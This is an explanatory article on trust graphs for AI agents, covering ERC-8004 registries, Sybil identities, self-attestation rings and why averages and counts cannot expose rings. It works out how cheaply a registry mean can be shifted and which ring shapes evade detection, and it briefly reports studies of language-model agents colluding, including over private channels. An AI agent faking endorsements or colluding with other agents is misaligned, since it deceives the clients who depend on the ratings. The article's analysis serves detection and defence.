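# Trust Graphs for Multi-Agent Systems: Who Vouches for Whom, and How Rings of Mutual Endorsement Are Detected

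## Endorsements between agents drawn as a graph

A trust graph shows who has vouched for whom. Its nodes are identities, and an arrow from one node to another stands for an endorsement, a payment or some other recorded link. Computer scientists have used such graphs since the 1990s to decide which cryptographic keys, file-sharing peers and website members to trust. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are software systems, usually built on a language model, that act, pay or delegate work under their own identity. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation that controls it.

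An agent that works only inside one company has little use for a trust graph, because the company can inspect every agent it meets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. They share the least governance in open environments, where agents use public infrastructure and no central authority sets the rules. An agent that needs a contract translated there finds little more than a listing, and may be unable to check that the agent behind it has the identity or skill it advertises. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the basic problems of open agent networks. Existing internet tools do not help much. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues,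 2026) points out that web certificates authenticate a domain but do not show how its operator behaves, and that the common agent protocols settle how two parties communicate but not whether either should rely on the other.

First-hand experience is better evidence than an endorsement, but an agent has none with a stranger. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, gives the scarcity of such experience as one reason participants pool what they know. It defines reputation as the public's opinion of a party, and trust as one party's confidence in another for a given purpose.

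The purpose of an endorsement is easy to overlook because the word covers several different claims. Someone who signs another person's encryption key asserts that the key belongs to the person named on it, which can be true even if that person is a swindler. Other endorsements assert an ability, such as translating contracts well, or past conduct, such as delivering a job accepted on Tuesday. Only a claim about conduct refers to an event that a third party might look up. None of these claims implies that the endorsed agent is a good judge of other agents, but anyone who follows a chain of endorsements assumes it is. Scuttlebutt's *Using Trust in Open Networks*, a guide from a peer-to-peer social network, warns that trust between agents does not always carry over from one link to the next, and that distrust never does. If A distrusts B and B distrusts C, A can't conclude anything about C from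 that.

The practice began with PGP, an encryption program from 1991 that let users sign one another's keys. A stranger's key could then arrive with signatures from people the recipient already knew, and users called the result the web of trust. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, calculated a limit on how well any rule for interpreting these signatures could resist an attacker, and used network flow to build a rule that reached it. Levien then tried a related rule on Advogato, a free-software community site whose members certified one another, and described the experience in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004). EigenTrust, from the same period, gave every peer in a file-sharing network a score computed from the whole matrix of trust values. Registries for agents came much later. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed a standard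 for them in *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. By mid-May, they listed more than 170,000 agents across three blockchains, according to Xiong and colleagues.

### How ERC-8004 records an agent and its feedback

A blockchain is a public ledger that lets anyone add entries but not remove them unnoticed. ERC-8004 puts three registries on such a ledger, each a small program that accepts entries in a fixed format.

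The Identity Registry issues a token for each agent, of the type used for digital collectibles. The agent's identifier combines the token's serial number, the blockchain and the registry's address. An optional link in the token points to a file stored elsewhere, in which the owner lists the agent's name, description and service addresses. Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can transfer it. A transfer clears the agent's registered payout wallet, but feedback stays attached to the serial number, so a buyer also acquires the agent's past ratings.

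The Reputation Registry holds the endorsements. Xiong and colleagues write a single item of feedback as

$$f = (a, c, v, d, t_1, t_2),$$

where $a$ is the agent, $c$ the address of the client who rates it, $v$ a number and $d$ the count of its decimal places, so that $v = 9950$ with $d = 2$ reads as 99.50. The tags $t_1$ and $t_2$ are free text naming what the number measures, such as uptime or success rate. For this reason *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) speaks of a tag-based reputation graph: a 99 for uptime and a 99 for success rate are both arrows into the same agent, but they assert different things. The client can attach a file with more detail, including proof that a payment took place, and can later revoke the rating, which marks the entry without deleting it. Anybody may append a reply.

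The rules on who may rate whom have changed since the first draft. In that draft, De Rossi and colleagues required every participant to register as an agent, and the agent that did the work had to authorise its client's feedback in advance. The deployed registry accepts feedback from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and approved operators, according to the documentation of QuickNode, a blockchain infrastructure company. But the program compares only addresses, and creating a new address is free, so an owner can rate the agent from a second wallet. In the security notes of a draft that Ethereum published, the standard's designers acknowledged that fake raters could inflate an agent's reputation even with advance authorisation, and they left it to outside services to work out which reviewers deserve weight.

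The open rule also makes the graph harder to draw. An arrow in the registry starts at a wallet, which may belong to a registered agent, a person or a script. To graph only endorsements between agents, an analyst has to match the rating addresses with the owners' and payout wallets of registered agents, and many addresses will have no match. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that ordinary wallets gave most of the feedback and agents seldom rated each other.

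The Validation Registry is designed to hold independent checks of an agent's work, which would be stronger evidence than a client's opinion. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

### One principal, many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguished entities from identities, which earlier work on online identity had tended to conflate. An entity is the actual participant, such as a machine and whoever runs it. An identity is the label under which an entity appears to others, such as a string derived from a cryptographic key. Good cryptography prevents anyone else from using the label, but it does not show that two labels belong to two participants. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, so a Sybil identity is one of many that a single principal secretly runs. Secrecy is part of the definition,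 so fifty agents that a firm openly operates under its own name are not Sybil identities.

Douceur examined whether participants can keep out fake identities by vouching for each other. He considered a system that first tests newcomers directly by giving each a puzzle that takes most of an ordinary computer's effort. An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as $\rho$ participants, or as any number if the puzzles are not simultaneous, because the attacker can then solve them one after another. Suppose the system also admits anyone for whom $q$ accepted identities vouch. If $q = 3$, an attacker three times as strong as the weakest participant can get three identities through the test, and those three can then vouch for any number of others. Raising $q$ helps only while it exceeds the number of identities attackers can get through the test, and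 Douceur argued that no large system can count on that. He concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

Douceur's result is limited to an admission rule that counts vouchers and ignores how they are connected to everyone else. Methods that use the whole graph mostly assume that fake identities will exist, and are designed to limit what their owner can gain from them.

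Moltbook shows how far the number of identities can exceed the number of principals when registration is unrestricted. The site, a social network where AI agents post, vote and collect "karma", drew wide attention at the end of January 2026 and advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's database was publicly accessible and showed about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each. The site had no rate limit, so a short loop of code could register millions of agents, and it had no way to tell an AI agent from a person with a script.

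The average of 88 agents per owner does not show how the agents were distributed, and running many agents on a site built for agents does not prove bad intent. Wiz attributed the ratio to how new such platforms are. But a principal with 88 identities could draw $88 \times 87 = 7{,}656$ arrows among them, one from each identity to every other, without any outsider taking part. The database also exposed every agent's login token, so a stranger could have acted under any name on the site and made endorsements that looked the same as real ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* accordingly lists ambiguous attribution among the platform's weaknesses.

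### An example network

Seven agents can illustrate most of what graph methods do. S, A, B and C are honest and each have a different principal. A single principal secretly runs X, Y and Z. Every endorsement has a rating of 100.

| Agent | Endorses | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| S | A, B | nobody |
| A | B, C | S, C |
| B | C | S, A |
| C | A; later, by mistake, X | A, B |
| X | Y, Z | Y, Z; later C |
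| Y | X, Z | X, Z |
| Z | X, Y | X, Y |

Each agent is a node, and each endorsement is a directed edge from the endorser to the agent it endorses. For example, S endorses A, but A has not endorsed S. The edge's weight is the rating, which is 100 on all twelve original edges. Formally, the graph is $G = (V, E, w)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes, $E$ is the set of ordered pairs $(u, v)$ such that $u$ endorses $v$, and $w(u, v)$ is the weight of that edge. Every agent except S starts with exactly two incoming endorsements.

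S is a seed, an identity that the observer decided to trust before looking at any ratings. It might be an auditor or an agent that the observer runs. Nobody endorses S, and a method that starts from S does not require anyone to.

A path is a sequence of edges in which each begins where the last one ended, such as S → A → C. A path that returns to its starting point, such as A → B → C → A or X → Y → X, is a cycle. A strongly connected component is a largest possible set of nodes that can all reach one another. The example has three components: {A, B, C}, {X, Y, Z} and {S}, which is alone because no edge leads back to it. The honest trio and the fake trio are both components, so belonging to a component is not evidence of fraud.

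Before C's mistake, no path runs from S to X, Y or Z. Then C endorses X, for example because X did one small job properly. That edge is an attack edge, a link from an honest identity to one that an adversary controls. S now reaches X through A and C, and reaches Y and Z in one more step. The two components stay separate because no path leads back from X to C. The adversary can merge them at any time by having X endorse A, after which each of the six agents other than S can reach the other five. An adversary can add any edge that starts at its own identities, but it needs an honest agent's mistake or stolen key to add one that starts at that agent.

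### Endorsements, interactions and dependencies

So far every edge has been an endorsement, a statement that one identity makes about another. A trust graph should also include two other kinds of edge, and an analyst who confuses the three kinds will misread the graph.

An interaction edge records that one identity paid another or handed it a task. Agents increasingly pay through x402, a protocol that settles a payment in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency) within an ordinary web request. Because ERC-8004 stores a payout wallet for each agent, Xiong and colleagues could attribute some of these payments to registered agents. A payment from C to X shows that money moved, but not whether C was satisfied.

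A dependency edge records that an identity relies on an owner, source of funds, underlying model or source of information that others may rely on too. No agent has to assert it. If the ledger shows that one account supplied the first funds of X, Y and Z, dependency edges run from all three to that account, and their six endorsements of each other look much more like one party's opinion of itself. A, B and C might also share a dependency, such as the same language model from the same company. That would not put them under one principal's control, but it could lead them to make the same mistake about X.

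Some of these links are much easier for an outsider to find than others. The current owner of an ERC-8004 token is public, and so are most movements of money between wallets, though tracing those takes work. But the registration file in Ethereum's draft, which has fields for a name, a description, an image and service addresses, has none for the language model that the agent runs on.

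## What a self-attestation ring is, and which honest groups look like one

A self-attestation ring is a set of identities, under common control or bound by an agreement, whose good standing comes mainly from endorsing one another. X, Y and Z form one in the example network. Some writers instead use the term for a pattern of arrows. In the blog post *Trust Signal Failure Modes*, kai-familiar (2026) gives the example of Alice attesting Bob, Bob attesting Carol and Carol attesting Alice, and adds that such a ring provides no signal if it is disconnected from the seed. But three honest newcomers could produce the same pattern, and X, Y and Z would no longer be disconnected from the seed once C had endorsed X by mistake.

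### What makes a group a ring

A self-attestation ring is a group of identities that somebody coordinates, that get most of their endorsements from each other, and that have little independent evidence supporting them. Each of these conditions excludes some kind of honest group.

Without coordination, the members of a ring may just be agents that often work together. A, B and C each rate the others from their own experience, and none would change a rating because another did. Coordination can come from a single principal or from an agreement between several. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a study of language-model agents that judge each other's work, uses a strict test for an agreement, taken from earlier research. Either one agent promises to accept the other's work and the other promises the same in response, or one proposes a rule for both and the other explicitly accepts it. Applying this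 test requires a transcript of what the agents told each other, which a registry of ratings does not contain. The test would also miss a bought endorsement, because the buyer pays with money rather than a favourable verdict.

The second part can be measured. For a group $R$, the share of endorsement that comes from inside is

$$\phi(R)=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}\sum_{v\in R}w(u,v)}{\sum_{u\in V}\sum_{v\in R}w(u,v)},$$

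where the numerator adds up the ratings that members gave each other and the denominator adds up all the ratings they received. A firm whose fifty agents earn their ratings from customers has a low share, however tightly the firm controls them. For {X, Y, Z} the share is 600/600, or 100%, and C's mistake lowers it to 600/700, about 86%. For {A, B, C} it is 400/600, about 67%.

That difference disappears if S is counted as part of the honest group. Nobody endorses S, so {S, A, B, C} also has a share of 100%, as does any whole network. The honest group is better supported only because the observer had reasons for trusting S that are not in the graph.

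This is why the definition also mentions independent evidence, meaning evidence that the group could not have produced alone. Two agents may have endorsements only from each other but have also passed a third party's test, which would be a good reason to hire them even without the endorsements. Records of work between members are not independent evidence. Hoffman and colleagues describe colluders who carry out real transactions with each other and so collect verifiable praise faster than honest participants can. Some colluders also deal honestly with outsiders, so a few good outside ratings do not show that a group is honest. Because "mainly" and "little" are matters of degree, some groups will be borderline.

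### Shapes that rings take

The word "ring" suggests a circle, but here it has the same sense as in "smuggling ring". The table compares six arrangements.

| Shape | Identities | Endorsements | Most received by one identity | Contains a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating through a second identity | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Reciprocal pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Cycle | 10 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Clique | 10 | 90 | 9 | Yes |
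| Star | 10 | 9 | 9 | No |
| Layers of 6, 3 and 1 | 10 | 9 | 3 | No |

Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher, used second identities to rate his own papers. Some journals let authors suggest reviewers, and Moon suggested names whose email addresses led to him or his colleagues. According to Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System* (2014), an editor became suspicious because the reviews often arrived within 24 hours. Moon admitted writing many of the reviews himself, and the publisher's journals retracted 28 papers.

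In a reciprocal pair, two identities endorse each other. A check for such pairs misses a longer cycle, because each member endorses only the next one. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) defines a collusion ring in peer review as a sequence of reviewers in which each favourably reviews a paper by the next, and the last reviews a paper by the first. In 2021 AAAI, a large AI conference, stopped pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, 2024), but that rule does not prevent a cycle of three.

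In a clique, every member endorses every other, as X, Y and Z do. This gives each member many endorsements, but the number of arrows grows roughly with the square of the number of members.

In a star, many throwaway identities endorse one target and get no endorsements back. A search for cycles misses this pattern, because a cycle must enter and leave every identity on its route, and no arrow enters the raters or leaves the target. Each identity is therefore its own strongly connected component. The star in the table still gives its target nine endorsements, as many as each member of the clique receives, with a tenth as many arrows.

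ERC-8004 is well suited to stars, because almost any wallet can give feedback but only a registered agent can receive it, so a wallet without an agent can't be part of a cycle. Xiong and colleagues found campaigns close to a star shape in the registry.

Layers hide where the endorsements come from. In the table's example, six identities endorse three others, so that each of the three has two endorsements, and the three then endorse the target. Someone who looks up the target's endorsers sees that all three are endorsed, and has to look up the six as well to find that nobody vouches for them.

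Real rings may mix these shapes. Scientific American also describes an investigation at the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, which found 130 suspicious reviewer accounts and authors who reviewed and cited each other at an unusual rate. One engineer, Peter Chen, was a co-author of nearly all the papers in question, and the publisher retracted 60. A ring's endorsements can also reach people who never joined it. When a couple of authors asked for their papers back, the publisher said its decision was final even if they had known nothing of Chen or the ring.

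### A ring in academic peer review

In a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a ring of real researchers that operated at an unnamed conference in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The large conferences he had helped organise have about 5,000 reviewers each and accept 15% to 25% of submissions. Authors submit papers without their names. Reviewers, many of whom are also authors, look at titles and abstracts and bid for the papers they feel qualified to review.

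The members of the ring submitted their own papers and secretly told each other the titles. They concealed their conflicts of interest and bid on each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Members who were assigned each other's papers wrote very positive reviews, and some may have lobbied the senior reviewers privately. Members occasionally threatened honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Some temporarily changed their displayed names during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for defending weak papers.

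The threats and lobbying make sense because a ring at a conference rarely controls all of a paper's reviews, so its members need outsiders to agree or keep quiet. They also benefit because honest reviewers often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of a major machine-learning conference had two committees review the same tenth of the submissions, and one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. A glowing review of a paper that others dislike is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

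Littman relied on an investigation by the conference's program chairs, who have not published the details. His account is good evidence of how a ring can work, but not of how common rings are. He also wrote that senior researchers had trapped some people into collusion, so not every member takes part willingly.

### Circularity, collusion, Sybil control and dependence

The ring Littman described combined four things that are easy to confuse but can each occur alone. Its members reviewed each other (circularity) because they had agreed to (collusion). Some used more than one account (Sybil control), and they concealed ties that should have disqualified them as reviewers (dependence).

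**Circularity** means that a path of endorsements leads back to where it began, and it depends only on the arrows in the graph. The endorsements among A, B and C are circular even though the three belong to different principals, have made no deal, and formed their opinions separately.

**Collusion** is an agreement between separate principals about what they will endorse. Suppose a company pays a stranger's agent to give the company's own agent a rating of 100. This adds a single arrow between two real businesses with no earlier connection. Collusion does not require fake accounts. Jecmen and colleagues point out that fake accounts are hard to create on common peer-review platforms, so colluders there may more often use their real identities. Among AI agents, collusion may not even require a plan by the principals. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion in cooperative agent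 teams, found that giving otherwise benign agents a private channel could increase collusion.

**Sybil control** means that one principal secretly runs several identities. For example, someone might register ten agents to claim ten sign-up bonuses and never have them rate anybody. These agents don't form a self-attestation ring, because they make no endorsements. This isn't collusion either, since collusion requires an agreement between at least two principals.

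**Dependence** is a tie between an endorser and the endorsed agent, or between several endorsers, that could sway an endorsement without any agreement. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) covers an analysis of papers from two publishers. In more than 10,000 of them, the journal's policy barred the editor from handling the paper because of a past collaboration with an author. Such an editor may have been too lenient or may have judged the paper fairly. The breach alone does not show that editor and author agreed on anything. Agents that run on the same language model are dependent in a similar way.

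Circularity, Sybil control, dependence and collusion each require different evidence. An analyst can establish circularity from the endorsement graph alone. Showing Sybil control requires records of ownership or funding, and showing dependence requires information about what the endorsers have in common. Collusion is the hardest to establish because it consists of an understanding between the parties. *Colosseum* found that no single signal captures collusion, because what agents told each other could differ from what they did, so it classifies direct, hidden and attempted collusion separately.

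### Honest groups that look like rings

Suppose a translation company's agent buys invoicing from another company's agent, which buys translations in return. Both do the work and rate each other 100, so the ratings form a reciprocal pair and the payments run both ways. If many other customers have rated both agents, an observer can ignore the mutual ratings and still know a good deal about each agent. But if the two are each other's only customers, nothing in the ratings or payments distinguishes them from colluders who trade for show. The observer can then give the ratings little weight without accusing either company of collusion.

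Small specialist communities are a larger version of the same problem. Few people can judge work in a narrow field, and those few tend to judge each other. Jecmen and colleagues looked for such groups in reviewers' bids at a 2021 conference on autonomous agents. They drew an arrow from one reviewer to another if the first had bid on a paper by the second, and measured a group's density as the fraction of possible arrows present. Some groups of ten had a density of at least 80%, but no group of eight to twelve had every possible arrow. A ring of ten could therefore hide among honest groups by leaving out a fifth of its bids.

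The data did not include authorship, so these figures rely on a reconstruction that the researchers made by sampling from declared conflicts of interest. They also assumed that everyone in the data was honest, since colluders would probably have opted out of its release. A bid is only a request to review a paper, made before reading it, so endorsements may be less dense than bids. Still, the result shows that a dense group can arise without any agreement among its members.

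*CABAL* (2026), a simulation of collusive bidding in peer review, builds its rings from specialist communities of this kind. A reviewer can join a ring only if their expertise matches every existing member's papers and vice versa, and members target only papers they might plausibly have bid on anyway. The simulation compares honest and collusive behaviour with the same members and target papers, so the set-ups differ only in whether the reviewer knows about the arrangement. A well-designed ring would therefore consist of people with good reasons to be interested in each other's work, so matching expertise does not rule out a ring.

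A newcomer can look suspicious simply because few agents have met it. According to the blog post on attestation rings, one account scored 100 on a service that counts signed statements about work, based on four statements from three endorsers, but close to zero on a second score based on position in a network of followers. The author explained that the account had done real work but was only nine days old. A small ring would produce a similar pair of scores.

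Agents that belong to one owner and rate each other openly are a different case, because they really are under common control. If their standing comes mainly from these ratings, they meet the definition of a ring, which does not require secrecy. But they are not Sybil identities, and they need not mislead anyone. A reader who knows the owner can treat all the ratings as one company's opinion of its own products, but a scoring program that ignores the owner may count each rating as an independent opinion. A program that assumes each wallet has one owner can make the opposite mistake and group unrelated agents together, since a wallet that holds many identities may belong to a platform that registers agents for its customers.

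The members of a ring may be good at their work. For example, three excellent translation agents might be run by three companies that have promised that their agents will endorse each other regardless of quality. Every endorsement is true, but none helps a customer decide. If an honest endorser approves 90% of good agents and 20% of bad ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an agent is good by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. Three independent approvals multiply the odds by $4.5^3$, or about 91. A ring member approves the others whether they are good or bad, so its approval multiplies the odds by $1/1 = 1$, and any number of such approvals leaves them unchanged. A customer who finds the ring therefore has reason to ignore all six endorsements among the three agents, but the discovery does not show that the agents translate badly.

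## Why an average or a count of ratings cannot show a ring

Marketplaces usually summarise an agent's ratings as an average, a number of reviews or both. These are flat scores, which depend only on the ratings an agent received and not on who gave them or how the raters are connected. An agent rated by members of its own ring therefore gets the same score as an agent that received the same ratings from unconnected raters.

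To put this exactly, let $R(v)$ be the list of ratings that agent $v$ received, without the raters' names. A flat score is some rule $f$ applied to that list,

$$s(v) = f(R(v)),$$

so two agents with the same list have the same score. In the example network, before C's mistake, A has ratings of 100 from S and C, and X has ratings of 100 from Y and Z. Both lists are {100, 100}, and so are those of B, C, Y and Z. No choice of $f$ can separate A from X, whether $f$ is a simple average or a neural network trained on millions of lists.

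Longer and more varied lists of ratings do not help. Suppose an honest agent has forty ratings of different sizes. Anyone who can create identities freely can create forty, have each give one of those ratings to an agent they own, and get the same score. Uniform praise is weak evidence of a ring, because the ring's owner can mix in a few 80s and because ratings of exactly 100 are common anyway. Xiong and colleagues found a sharp peak at 100 on Ethereum. Copying becomes harder only if each rating must come with something costly, such as a payment, and then the protection comes from the cost, not the formula.

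Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. They call a voting rule strongly false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting several votes. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reports that when voters' preferences are unrestricted, the only such rules are those that ignore the votes. The paper also cites a result for voters who choose a set of objects and have a narrower range of preferences. In that setting, the rules that withstand duplicate votes accept an object either if it has at least one vote or only if the vote is unanimous. Neither would suit a registry of agents, because an owner could supply the one required endorsement from a second wallet, and a unanimity rule would let any rival block anyone.

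### Four flat scores on the example network

The mean, the count and the median need no explanation. The fourth common flat score comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who treated an agent's next job as an event with an unknown probability of going well. Before any feedback, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After an amount $r$ of positive feedback and $s$ of negative feedback, the probability follows a beta distribution, whose expected value is

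$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

An unrated agent scores 0.5, and an agent with seven good reports and one bad one scores $8/10 = 0.8$. Unlike a mean, the formula distinguishes one good report out of one (0.67) from a hundred out of a hundred (0.99). A partly positive rating, such as 70 out of 100, adds 0.7 to $r$ and 0.3 to $s$.

The basic model assumes that the probability never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, but an agent may get worse. Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the $i$-th of $n$ reports by $\lambda^{n-i}$. With $\lambda = 1$ every report keeps full weight, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the latest counts. The weighting takes account of the order of the reports but still not of who made them.

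| Flat score | A, B and C | X, Y and Z before C's mistake | X after C's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Count | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Beta score, no forgetting | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

After a single mistake by an honest agent, the count and the Beta score both rank X above every honest agent in the network. Both rank an agent higher when it has more good ratings, which is sensible if the ratings are independent. Jøsang and Ismail state that assumption and say that nobody's feedback may enter the sum twice. Y and Z have one principal, so their two ratings are one opinion entered twice, but the formula cannot account for that. Jøsang and Ismail mention a similar case, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first.

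Counting how often agents are used, instead of how they are rated, has the same weakness. *Internet 3.0* (2025) describes a simulated market with a clique of five to ten agents that preferentially called one another. Of the four ranking methods compared, the one based on usage alone gave the clique the most weight.

### The price of moving a mean

ERC-8004's reputation registry does not store a score for each agent. It offers a function that returns the mean of the ratings from whichever clients and tags the caller lists. Xiong and colleagues worked out how easily an attacker can shift that mean. Suppose an agent has $n$ ratings with mean $m$, and somebody wants to move the mean to a target $t$ with one more rating $v$. The new mean is $(nm+v)/(n+1)$, and setting this equal to $t$ gives

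$$v = (n+1)t - nm.$$

If an agent has ten ratings that average 60, a single rating of $11 \times 90 - 10 \times 60 = 390$ raises the average to 90. The registry accepts that rating because it allows values up to $10^{38}$ in either direction. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring the mean to zero. More honest ratings make the required value larger, but no real agent will ever have enough of them to push it past the registry's limit.

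Even honest entries can distort the mean, because clients may record any quantity. On Base, another of the three blockchains in the study, 764 entries exceeded 100, and 730 of these reported revenue. A typical one, about 1,620, would raise the example agent's mean from 60 to about 202.

An obvious remedy is to cap ratings at a maximum $v_{\max}$. An attacker then needs several ratings at the maximum. With $k$ of them the mean is $(nm + k v_{\max})/(n+k)$, which reaches $t$ when

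$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(t-m)}{v_{\max}-t} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a cap of 100, the agent with ten ratings that average 60 now needs $10 \times 30/10 = 30$ perfect ratings to reach 90. Lowering a score near the top is much easier. If ten ratings average 90, five ratings of zero bring the mean down to 60, because each zero lies much further from the target than a rating of 100 does in the other direction.

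Few agents have even ten ratings, so most need far fewer than thirty perfect ratings to raise their average to 90. The average number of ratings per rated agent was 2.0 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain (BSC). For tags that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed just one perfect rating to reach 90. Depending on the blockchain, between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

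The registry doesn't require proof that a job took place, so an attacker pays only the transaction fee. For the median agent, the fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median Base agent with attributable payments had received $0.70 through x402, 259 times the cost of the attack there. This ratio is only a rough guide to the incentive, because past income is not the same as what an attacker could gain from a better score, and the study did not examine whether altered scores had cost any customer money. But the researchers left out payments to shared wallets and escrow accounts, so the agents may have earned more than was counted. And at a quarter of a cent, even a very small gain would cover the cost of an attack.

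### Medians, caps and weighted ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values. One absurd rating then has almost no effect. An attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control a median. That takes three new ratings for an agent with two, and 1,553 for the agent with 1,552, which would cost about $4.20 at the median fee on Base.

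A median protects honest ratings from a dishonest minority, so it is most useful against slander of an established agent. It does not help against a ring whose members are rated only by each other, because their lists contain no honest ratings. In the registry, honest raters may not be the majority, since Xiong and colleagues flagged more than half of the reviewers on each blockchain as probable Sybil identities.

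Filters that discard unusual opinions depend on the same majority. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes one that Whitby and colleagues built for the Beta system. The filter calculates a seller's score from all buyers' ratings, removes any buyer whose ratings are too far from that score, and repeats both steps until no more buyers are removed. If most of the buyers are fake, the filter removes the honest ones.

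A cap on each rater's influence addresses a different abuse, repeated ratings from one wallet. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a cap would reduce those entries to a single opinion. Applying it requires knowing which ratings share a wallet, so the score is no longer strictly flat, but it still does not depend on which wallets they are. The same ratings would produce the same capped score whether they came from 1,181 strangers or from 1,181 wallets with one owner. Xiong and colleagues therefore also propose a cap per principal, which requires evidence of who controls the wallets.

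Separate wallets cost money, and the total can be large where honest competitors are very popular. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to push a service up a ranking based on x402 payments, with a fee of $0.017 for each fake payment. A place in the top 25 cost $310 and a place in the top ten $848, but first place cost $217,539. The formula counts distinct payers, but the price of first place corresponds to 12.8 million fees in a sample with only 136,646 buyers, so the paper seems to have counted payments instead. Either way, a count is expensive to forge only when the attacker has to overtake a hugely popular service, and most markets for specialised agents will not have one.

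Jøsang and Ismail also suggested giving more weight to raters who are themselves well rated. On the example network, this makes the ranking worse than a flat score does. Under their formula, a rater without positive feedback has no weight. Nobody has endorsed S, so its endorsements of A and B are ignored, and each of the two is left with one effective rating. X, Y and Z endorse each other, so each keeps two effective ratings. The weighted score therefore ranks the whole ring above A and B, even though S is the only agent that the observer had reason to trust.

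### Shrinkage for thin evidence, and a simulation of colluders

Another reply accepts that ratings may be dishonest and makes a few of them count for little. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a platform called Cairn on this idea. Agents look up a tool, data source or other agent there before using it, and rate it afterwards with a score from 0 to 1. Cairn starts from the Beta score $E$ and pulls it towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

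$$\text{score} = cE + (1-c)\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{r+s}{r+s+3}.$$

The quantity $c$ measures confidence, and Cairn reports it with the score. It is 0 for an unrated agent, so a caller can tell an unknown agent from an average one. Both $r$ and $s$ halve every three days unless new ratings arrive. One rating of zero lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

Shrinkage lowers the scores of small rings, but it lowers those of small honest groups in the same way. With fresh ratings, all six agents in the example score 0.60, and C's mistake raises X to 0.65. A larger ring can offset the shrinkage by supplying more ratings. If 49 throwaway identities each give one target a perfect rating, the target scores 0.95 with a confidence of 0.94.

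The three-day half-life may help a ring. An honest specialist's score returns to almost exactly 0.5 if its only ratings are two good ones from last month, while a ring's owner can schedule new ratings every day. Chard and colleagues argue that an agent cannot refresh its own reputation, because only new evidence from third parties keeps the score up. But the same owner's second identity counts as a third party unless something else exposes it. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, which could slow an attacker, but its designers acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

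They also tested the scoring method in a simulation with a slightly stronger pull towards 0.5. In each round an agent picked another, gave it a task, saw whether the answer was correct and submitted a rating. Colluders answered correctly only for members of their own clique, whom they rated 1.0, and they rated everyone else 0.0. When agents picked partners at random, the scores identified the colluders as long as they were a minority. Beyond that point detection deteriorated rapidly and then collapsed. Slanderers, who gave every other agent a zero, had a similar effect. They caused almost no false accusations while they were few, but near-total failure once they approached half of the population.

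The method worked against small cliques because random assignment kept sending honest agents to the colluders, who gave them wrong answers and received bad ratings. Registries rarely assign raters at random, so a ring can avoid outsiders. It can also serve outsiders well enough to escape complaints, and it can add identities until it is the majority.

The choice of partners also affected how well the scores identified agents that always gave wrong answers. The researchers measured detection with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, but 0.07 when they dealt only with partners that already had a good score and enough evidence behind it. Suspect agents received no new ratings once other agents stopped using them. A marketplace that hides poorly rated agents could therefore lose the evidence it needs to keep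 them hidden.

### What flat scores remain good for

When the raters are honest, a flat score can be very accurate. Some agents in the Cairn simulation made mistakes at a fixed rate but rated others truthfully, and their final scores differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. A company that runs all the agents in a network, or a tester who assigns the raters, can come close to these conditions. The Beta score is then a good choice because it takes little computation and accounts for the amount of evidence.

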